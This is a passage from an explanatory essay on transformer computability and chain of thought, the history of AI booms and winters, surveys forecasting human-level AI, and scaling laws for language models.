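3. So the transformer writes the same first token for a sum with *C* more ones. By the same reasoning it also writes the same second token, and so on through the whole chain of thought and the answer.
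4. The correct answers differ by *C*, so the transformer gets at least one of them wrong.

With numbers rounded to three decimal places, the proof may need as many as 6.3 billion repetitions per layer to guarantee this failure.

Even with unlimited precision, a softmax transformer may not be able to do long sums correctly. If it has *L* layers, changing any one token except the last in an *n*-token input changes the output scores by at most a constant times (ln *n*)^(*L*−1)/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. But changing one digit in a long sum changes the correct answer, so the margin between the scores of right and wrong tokens must also shrink towards zero. Qiao and colleagues leave open whether some transformer with unlimited precision could get every answer right.

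These results do not contradict the earlier proofs of Turing completeness, because those proofs allow some part of the transformer to grow. Cui, Wei and He (2026) reviewed the literature in *Position* and found that most proofs increase both the precision and the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Such a proof shows that a suitable transformer exists for each input length, but not that a single transformer works for all lengths.

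The closest thing to an exception is the construction in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025). It keeps the precision and the number of parameters fixed and lengthens only the window, in proportion to the memory the computation needs. But the way it encodes distances changes with the window's length, so the encoding has no fixed period *C* and Qiao and colleagues' argument does not apply.

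The required growth can also be slow. In Brosamle and Eckstein's construction, as Qiao and colleagues describe it, precision grows as the logarithm of the logarithm of the running time, so squaring the number of steps adds only a constant number of bits. The number of layers grows as the logarithm of the running time. Strictly speaking, a laptop isn't Turing-complete either, because its memory is finite. The difference is that people can add memory to a laptop without redesigning its processor.

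### Agents

An agent gives a transformer this kind of expandable memory. Qiao and colleagues define an agent as one transformer that decides what to do next, another that does it, an external memory, and a few simple tools. The same transformer can fill both roles with different prompts.

To simulate a Turing machine, the agent keeps the tape in its memory, with the machine's current state written next to the scanned symbol. In each round, the first transformer checks whether the machine has stopped. If it hasn't, a tool copies out the few symbols around the head, the second transformer computes their replacements, and another tool writes these into memory. Fixed precision is enough for both transformers because the second reads only a short text, and the first, which reads the whole memory, only has to detect whether a particular symbol appears in it. This works for any Turing machine, including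 a universal one, so a single agent can run any program.

The proof requires little of the transformer. A Turing machine is a finite table of rules with an unlimited tape, and the transformer only has to replace the table. Cui and colleagues point out that an agent with a tool for running Python programs is Turing-complete regardless of what the transformer does. Qiao and colleagues avoid this trivial result by using only tools that search, copy, replace and delete text.

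Cui and colleagues also show how much depends on what a system does when its text outgrows the window.

| Method | What a fixed transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| Replace older text with a summary | Only what a machine with a fixed amount of memory can. It cannot check additions of any length, or whether two strings of any length are identical |
| Add each new token to the end of a queue and drop the first | What a Turing machine can do with memory proportional to the input |
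| Read and write an external memory | Anything a Turing machine can |

Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI have commands for the first method. Its limit is mostly theoretical, because a window of a million tokens, each chosen from 100,000 possibilities, has 10^5,000,000 possible contents. A summary that leaves out something important will cause trouble long before the system runs out of possible contents.

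Qiao and colleagues tested agents on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. They used three language models: Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GLM4.5-air. In one condition, the model received the whole expression and could reason in writing before answering. In the other, it chose one operation at a time and calculated the result, which a tool put back into the expression. For 15/5 + 19/3, the agent replaced 15/5 with 3 in the first round, worked out the fraction 19/3 in the second, and added the two in the third to get 28/3.

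With 30 operations, the agents were more accurate by 23, 18 and 35 percentage points respectively. Over all lengths, GLM4.5-air got 83.4% right as an agent and 72.9% on its own. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but failures such as invalid formatting rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions, the agents sometimes only matched the single model or did worse. Each extra call adds a chance of error, so a calculation with 60 calls that are each 99% reliable succeeds only about 55% of the time.

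This is useful evidence that an external memory helps, but it does not test the theorem, which concerns far longer inputs. The agents could also write much more, because an agent had up to 512 tokens for each call, while a single model had 1,024 in total.

### Where chain of thought helps in practice

If chain of thought works by adding successive steps, it should help most with problems that need many steps. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The three models were Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. Each had to answer directly in one condition, usually within 32 or 64 tokens, and could reason for up to 2,048 tokens in the other. The figures below are ranges across the three models.

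| Benchmark | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 14–40% | 74–94% | +54 to +68 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 5–32% | 63–87% | +55 to +68 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 69–82% | 71–84% | +2 to +5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 82–95% | 86–95% | 0 to +3 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 52–74% | 46–85% | −29 to +23 |

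Within a single benchmark, chain of thought also helps more on problems with more equations. On the MATH problems with the fewest equations, the largest model got 45.5% right when it answered directly and 88.3% with chain of thought. On those with seven or more, its score rose from 15.4% to 82.7%. Memorised answers do not explain the gains in maths, because the gains remained at 60 to 65 points when Kurtulush tested versions of the GSM8K problems with different names and numbers.

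Kurtulush also predicted that chain of thought would hurt performance on the knowledge questions in MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but it didn't. The models may have seen many of these questions in training, which makes the small effect hard to interpret. Only the smallest model did much worse with chain of thought on HumanEval, and this remains unexplained. A model that writes more also does more computation, so the experiment cannot show that the benefit comes from the steps being *successive*. The theorem that inspired the experiment guarantees failure only for prompts of more than about 10^(10^34) tokens.

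Shell games are a cleaner test because theory predicts the score. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 moves, where each move was one of 60 possible rearrangements of five objects. Transformers that wrote down the arrangement after every move solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased this record before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance, or 1 in 60. Transformers trained without a record did well only on lists short enough for their number of layers.

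He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of larger open models on two sets of competition maths problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, while shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing all the reasoning. These results show that the models' answers depend on what the chain contains. They are weaker evidence that the problems *require* a chain, because nobody knows the best possible score without one, and the erased text often included the answer.

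### What training finds

All the proofs that transformers are Turing complete use weights chosen by hand. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, construct a single transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt, but warn that a transformer will not necessarily learn to work this way. Li and Wang note that a transformer with fixed weights could even carry out Levin search, and they consider this a form of general reasoning ability. But a transformer would run Levin search no faster than any other computer, so the search would still be too slow to be practical.

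Transformers can compute some functions that they can't feasibly learn, such as a secure cipher. Encryption takes polynomial time, so some transformer with a chain of thought encrypts every message correctly. But no feasible learner can learn the cipher from examples, so training would not find that transformer's weights.

Shell games, by contrast, are easy to learn, at least when the training data include the intermediate arrangements. There are 60 possible arrangements and 60 possible moves, so a transformer that writes down every arrangement only has to learn a table of 3,600 entries and apply it repeatedly. If it sees only the final answers, it has to learn a function that maps about 10^57 possible lists of 32 moves to their results. A chain of thought can therefore make a task easier to learn, as well as possible to express, if somebody supplies the steps. For much of what people do,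 nobody has written down the steps, so training has to find useful ones by trial and error.

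## How historians and researchers judge the pace since the 1930s

AI companies only began training language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers in about 2024, nearly ninety years after Turing described the universal machine. Today's models also depend on about ten other ideas that came between those two.

| Year | Idea | Its part in a 2026 language model | Where it came from |
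|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | Universal machine (Turing) | A general-purpose computer can run the model | Mathematical logic |
| 1943 | Model neuron (McCulloch and Pitts) | The network consists of simple units that combine their inputs | Brain research and logic |
| 1945 | Stored-program computer (von Neumann's written design) | Program and data share one memory | Computer engineering |
| 1948–51 | Statistical prediction of text (Shannon) | Training consists largely of predicting the next token | Information theory |
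| Late 1950s | Perceptron (Rosenblatt) | The network learns by adjusting its connection weights | Psychology |
| 1986 | Backpropagation (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams) | Training can adjust weights in many layers at once | Psychology and computer science |
| 2012 | Deep networks on graphics processors (AlexNet) | Training runs on cheap parallel hardware | Image recognition |
| 2014 | Attention | Each token can draw on the other tokens that matter to it | Machine translation |
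| 2017 | Transformer | The whole text goes through the network in parallel during training | Machine translation |
| 2018 | Generative pretraining (GPT) | One model, trained on a mass of text, serves many purposes | Language processing |
| 2017–22 | Reinforcement learning from human ratings | The model follows instructions | Reinforcement learning |
| 2024–25 | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | The model practises maths and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers | Reinforcement learning |

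Computability theory supplied the first row and influenced the next two. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, describes this influence in *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). McCulloch and Pitts claimed that real neurons work as on-off switches, which would make them equivalent to Turing machines. Von Neumann adopted their vocabulary and called the logic gates of his planned computer "neurons". The title of an earlier Haigh paper, *Actually, Turing Didn't Invent the Computer* (2013), suggests that even the computer may owe less to the theory than people often assume.

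None of the ideas in the later rows depends on a theorem about which functions are computable. They rely on probability, calculus and a great deal of experiment, and most are ways to find a good program or run it efficiently. So the theory of 1936 bears on whether an intelligent program exists, while nearly all the ideas since 1950 have been about whether we can find and run one in practice.

The table was compiled with hindsight, so it leaves out the research that occupied most of the field from the 1960s to the 1980s, because little of it is used in language models. It also leaves out computing power, though backpropagation was of limited use for years without enough of it. Researchers disagree about how much of the progress came from ideas and how much from computing power.

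### Artificial intelligence as a brand

Much of the work in the table went by other names at the time. Haigh, who studied AI in the early 1990s before becoming a historian, therefore treats "artificial intelligence" as a brand that different groups have attached to very different technologies.

The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He later wrote that he had wanted to avoid being associated with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, and to avoid arguing with its founder, Norbert Wiener. Haigh quotes this in the slides for *Artificial Intelligence*, a talk on the history of AI as a brand. The proposal listed "neuron nets" among its topics, but the field's leaders soon defined AI as the manipulation of symbols by logical rules. By the early 1980s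 its main textbooks had dropped neural networks, and Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences.

Research on neural networks continued under names other than AI, such as pattern recognition and machine learning. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group taught computers to transcribe speech by estimating how likely one word is to follow another, a direct ancestor of the method language models use. IBM did not regard the group's work as AI either. Even closely related methods could be classified differently. A*, a method for finding the shortest route, counts as AI because the team that published it in 1968 was programming a robot, but Edsger Dijkstra's similar earlier method does not.

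If Haigh is right, the name "AI" has been applied to different kinds of work since 1955, which makes it hard to say how fast AI has progressed. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the name did refer to a stable academic field with courses, journals and textbooks. Haigh writes on the *AI History Project* web page that this ordinary science somehow coexisted with talk of a revolution that was always a decade away.

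### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

The standard history of AI is a series of booms, each followed by a "winter" in which money and confidence disappeared. The winters are usually dated from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Techopedia's popular account says that generous American support in the 1960s ended by the mid-1970s, and defines the first winter by a shortage of funding.

The main evidence for that winter is a 1973 report by the applied mathematician James Lighthill for Britain's Science Research Council. Lighthill approved of research on industrial automation and of computing that helped explain the brain, but he opposed funding ambitious work to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence. In the standard account, British support for AI then collapsed, and funders elsewhere began to scrutinize the field more closely.

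Haigh rejects this account in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023). He says the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. He finds it unclear whether an attack on that laboratory could have caused an international collapse. American funding had a separate reason to change. Also in 1973, Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, from supporting work without a direct military purpose, out of concern about military power over universities during the Vietnam War.

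His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

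The kinds of evidence point in different directions for the 1970s, and also for the slump that began in the late 1980s.

| Evidence | 1970s | Late 1980s and 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Tighter at the few American laboratories that ARPA had favoured, and at Edinburgh | Investors left, and the Pentagon gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 |
| Membership and attendance | SIGART almost tripled between 1973 and 1978 | Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999 |
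| Publications | At least seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977; more mentions of AI in books | Mentions fell, and by 2010 were less than a third as frequent as at the peak |
| Working systems | Impressive demonstrations that seldom worked outside the laboratory | Cheque reading and speech recognition went on sale, often under other names |

The two accounts of the 1970s conflict less than they seem to. ARPA's new rules most threatened laboratories at places such as MIT and Stanford, whose researchers also gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Those laboratories could have had a hard decade while the rest of the field grew. Haigh's figures do refute the idea that AI research as a whole shrank, but joining a professional group takes little commitment. A rise in membership shows that more people were interested, but it is little evidence of whether machines were becoming more capable.

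Neither account makes the 1970s look good on that point. The most famous program of the time was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis. It answered typed questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and could resolve pronouns and explain its own actions. Winograd later said its celebrated dialogue had followed a careful script and that the program was never robust, even with blocks. Researchers were also applying the new theory of computational complexity, and found that almost all the problems they examined were NP-hard.

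### The slump after 1986

Historians agree that there was a second AI winter. Haigh thinks it lasted two decades, and describes its causes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). The boom of the 1980s was in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected in interviews with human experts. The best known, XCON, configured orders for the computer maker DEC. It started with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, and the market collapsed.

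Several ideas in the table developed during this slump. The backpropagation paper appeared in 1986, the year conference attendance peaked. In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), Haigh describes how IBM extended its statistical methods from speech to translation in the late 1980s and Bell Labs' neural networks were reading cheques commercially by 1996. A neural network conference that began in 1987 eventually became much larger than the main American AI conference. AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, so the slump was not worldwide.

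Money and attendance are poor measures of how fast ideas advance, at least when they cover only work labeled AI. The label was most popular while the field was investing in rules that proved too expensive to maintain. Other researchers developed the methods that replaced those rules when the label was least popular.

### Dreyfus and the first step

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in the 1960s, explained the disappointments differently. He accused researchers of assuming that any early success was a first step towards human intelligence, and that more steps of the same kind would eventually get there. He compared this to a man who climbs a tree and claims to have made progress towards the moon. His evidence was what happened when the makers of working systems tried to extend them.

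Chess is the clearest example of progress on one task that did not carry over to others. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes a 1983 account, according to which the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that the essence of great chess playing was also the core of human intellect. Chess programs later surpassed every human player, but their methods had little use elsewhere. Similarly, the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon designed in 1955, worked startlingly well on theorems from a logic textbook, but its approach disappointed when they tried to apply it generally in a program called the General Problem Solver.

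Dreyfus's criticism fits symbolic AI very well but neural networks less well. His reading implies that successes will stay isolated, but since about 2010 success with neural networks in one area has carried over to others. In 2009, Geoffrey Hinton and two students took the approach to Microsoft and within months matched a speech recognition system that had taken a large company more than a decade. Similar methods then spread to photographs, translation, the board game Go and the structure of proteins. This does not prove that the same route leads to general intelligence, since an approach can make a lot of progress and still fall short of that goal.

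Haigh made a similar criticism of language models in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025). He took the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle in which a game-show contestant improves the chance of winning a car by switching doors, and changed a word or two so that switching no longer helped. ChatGPT recommended switching in all six versions, including one in which the host had already revealed the car. Haigh concluded that ChatGPT was faking an understanding of the puzzle. The test fairly assessed the model he used, but the broader claim that producing text word by word tends to prevent new ideas has not held up, because language models have since helped prove famous conjectures.

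### What researchers expected

Turing guessed in 1950 that it would take about 50 years for educated people to accept talk of thinking machines. The founders of AI expected faster progress. In 1960 Simon predicted that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in organisations. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in a 1967 textbook on computability theory that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. *The New York Times*, as quoted in *The prospect of an AI winter*, called Rosenblatt's perceptron the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious.

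Simon and Minsky were both wrong, but famous cases like theirs may be a biased sample because people remember the boldest predictions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to be more systematic by collecting 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is near enough to excite people but far enough away that the forecaster won't soon be proved wrong.

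The economist Robin Hanson preferred to ask experts about past progress, which they know better than the future. He asked about a dozen researchers with long experience how far their own subfield had moved towards human level in the previous 20 years. The typical answer was 5 to 10%, usually with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, progress from the starting point to human level would take 200 to 400 years (20 / 0.10 to 20 / 0.05). The sample was tiny and informal, and the method assumes a constant pace.

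A later and much larger survey on a similar question had a very different result. In Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the median projection was that the respondent's own area would reach human level in 19 years. Sixty percent of respondents also said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

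### The AI Impacts surveys

That study, from October 2023, is the third in a series by the research group AI Impacts. The organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), the invitation did not mention risk and most respondents were paid to take part, both of which should reduce the bias from who chooses to answer.

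The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% at 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey.

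ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, which probably explains much of the jump. But for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the even-odds date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. It is hard to see why the overall forecast should move 13 years earlier when the forecasts for individual tasks moved so little.

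Other answers also suggest that the dates are very soft.

- **Wording.** People who named a year for a given probability put even odds 17 years away. People who gave a probability for a given year put them 34 years away.
- **Tasks and jobs.** A separate group answered about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Their date was 2116, which is 69 years later, although an occupation is made up of tasks.
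- **AI research.** The pooled forecast gave about a 25% chance of machines doing every task by the early 2030s. Yet, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports, the median chance of AI doing an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the averaging also matters. Suppose one researcher is certain that machines will reach the milestone in 2035, and another is certain of 2100. The average of their probability curves stays at exactly 50% for the 65 years in between, so the even-odds date could be any of those years.

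Other surveys defined the event differently, so only large differences between their dates mean much.

| Survey | Event | Even-odds date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| Machine learning researchers, 2019 | Machines do almost all tasks that people can do | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
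| AI Impacts, 2022 | Same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI outperforms most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The experts surveyed in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave about the same date before the deep learning boom as researchers did in 2023. Forecasters on the website Metaculus changed their forecasts far more. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that their median date for the first general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025.

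AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The most informative later survey is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers April and May 2026. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. They considered a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' overall chance of this happening by 2050 is therefore only about 0.8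 × 0.5 = 40%.

### How the forecasts have fared

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2047. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field has no resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods against. The founders' predictions that have expired were far too early. Recent forecasts about when particular abilities would arrive have mostly been too late.

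The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted the time horizon, which here means the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the expected rise had happened with over seven months of the year left.

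Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also says his own forecasts were too slow.

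Some experts have reacted by sharply revising their forecasts. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some now think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

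The panel's members underestimated progress over the next few months, but that makes their date of 2050 too late only if progress on longer software tasks leads to machines that can do everything else people do. Dreyfus doubted that progress in chess would lead there. The case for an earlier date is stronger than it was in Simon's time, because the same models now do many different kinds of work. But a forecast of when they will do all the work people do still depends on what they lack, which the surveys did not measure.

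## Scaling laws and the claim that scale has replaced theory

More computing power doesn't guarantee a better program, but for language models the benefit has been regular enough to predict. Developers predict it with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, the amount of training data and the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The formulas are fitted to measurements rather than derived from a theory of intelligence, and their success is a large part of the case that AI no longer needs such a theory.

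### How researchers make a scaling law

The loss is the same measure of prediction error as in compression, but with natural logarithms. It is the average of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the next token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69.

To find a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the loss of each, and fit a curve. The best-known example comes from Google DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula, in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens:

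L(*N*, *D*) = E + A / *N*^α + B / *D*^β

| Constants | What they describe | 2022 estimate | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | The loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A, α | The extra loss from having too few parameters, and how fast it shrinks | 406.4, 0.3392 | 482.01, 0.3478 |
| B, β | The extra loss from having too little text, and how fast it shrinks | 410.7, 0.2849 | 2085.43, 0.3658 |

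Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including the exam questions in MMLU, where it scored 67.5%, over 7 points higher.

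The 2022 advice was sound despite errors in the formula's constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and fitted the formula again. The 2022 constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size needs about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new constants imply about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla had. The original team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up.

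### What ten times the compute buys

With the corrected constants, the formula gives the following losses for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times the compute, split equally between parameters and text.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Loss that no amount of compute removes | 1.817 | 1.817 |
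| Loss that more parameters and text could remove | 0.157 | 0.104 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 |

The removable part of the loss falls by a third, but the total loss falls by less than 3%. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and could never exceed 16.2%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase has taken about 17 months.

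The two estimates of E differ by 0.12, more than twice the improvement from the tenfold increase. So the formula can predict the next model's performance well without reliably showing where improvement ends. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check their results.

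The formula also doesn't predict which abilities a model will have. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of them. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore look like the sudden arrival of an ability. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so the same drop in loss could come from better arithmetic or from better spelling of place names.

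Researchers can also fit curves directly to test scores. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It found that ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test, by 0.79, which would take a score of 50% to about 69%. But such a curve applies only to the test it came from, and someone must first devise that test and run models on it. Neither kind of curve explains how the model came to answer correctly.

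### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

By 2026, Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter was no longer standard. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimises training loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on far more text needs more training compute to reach the same loss but less compute each time it is used, and the saving grows if it writes long chains of thought or makes many attempts at each problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) therefore optimises the training budget and the number of attempts together.

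Reinforcement learning has needed laws of a different shape, because a success rate cannot rise above 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve for the share of maths problems that a model solves after training with compute *C*:

R(*C*) = R₀ + (Rmax − R₀) / (1 + (C½ / *C*)^*s*)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, Rmax is the ceiling, C½ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and *s* is the steepness. If a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and an *s* of 1, it reaches 40% with C½, 56% with ten times that compute, and 59.6% with a hundred times.

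Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 processor-hours on their experiments. In the largest, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000. They also found that some training methods have higher ceilings than others. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, a gain that more compute alone could not have produced if the estimate is right.

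It is less certain that the ceilings are real. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling, and found that both fitted the data almost perfectly. Both also forecast maths results very reliably for up to twice the compute, but their forecasts for coding and planning were worse. Forecasts over that range are useful for planning a training run but are little help in predicting where reinforcement learning will lead.

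In simpler settings, scaling laws can hold over a wider range of compute. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), agents learned to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game scores moved too erratically to extrapolate, so the researchers compared agents' scores on the same game levels and turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, and the trend held for up to 100 times more compute. However, the best model size in Craftax did not grow steadily with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that some environments may not have a scaling law.

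Developers can also use more compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) warns against treating this as a single budget, because it covers at least three methods: extending one chain of thought, making many complete attempts and choosing among them, and searching through partial solutions. The benefit of making many attempts can depend on whether the task's answers can be checked. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and a program can check the answers, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 65% of the time. Without a checker, the most common answer might have to be chosen, and if that answer is wrong, more attempts only make it more likely to be selected.

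Model size still matters when models think for longer. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that performance falls exponentially as problems get harder, and that the difficulty at which this happens grows as a power of the number of parameters.

### The case that scale has replaced theory

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early case for scale in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He argued that AI tends to improve as fast as its researchers get better hardware, and predicted that in the 2020s cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain.

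The estimate starts from the retina, whose job resembles what robot vision programs already did. In a book chapter from the same year, Moravec reckoned that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second for the whole brain.

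This was a very good hardware forecast, since the best consumer graphics cards of the 2020s perform roughly that many operations a second. But it doesn't explain how to find the program for intelligence. Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, which would take nearly 190 years at the speed Moravec estimated for the brain. A brain working at that speed would perform only about a tenth as many operations in its first 20 years. Either Moravec's estimate is too low, or people get much more out of their computation than Chinchilla did, perhaps because evolution had already found part of the program.

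Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers usually behave as if their computing power were fixed, so they build in their own knowledge of a problem. This helps in the short run, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and before long a general method that uses more of it performs better.

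One of Sutton's examples is chess, where he says most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game and were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive, deep search. His argument relies on a few famous historical examples, which cannot show how often hand-built knowledge helped. But it holds up well as a description of what happened in chess, and later in speech and translation.

Others criticize the same history. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI advances without a mature scientific theory because its measures of success are also its training targets. Engineers can train a system directly to do better on a measure, even if no one understands why it improves. Practical and ethical constraints prevent medical researchers from trying out treatments as freely.

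### Why scale still needed ideas

The claim that scale has replaced theory can mean that AI has advanced without an explanation of why its methods work, or that it has advanced without new ideas. There is good evidence for the first. The second is wrong, because the transformer and learning from feedback were both ideas that somebody had to think of and test. The Bitter Lesson itself recommends a kind of idea, namely methods such as search and learning that keep improving as computation grows. (Sutton later doubted that language models are the right method of this kind.)

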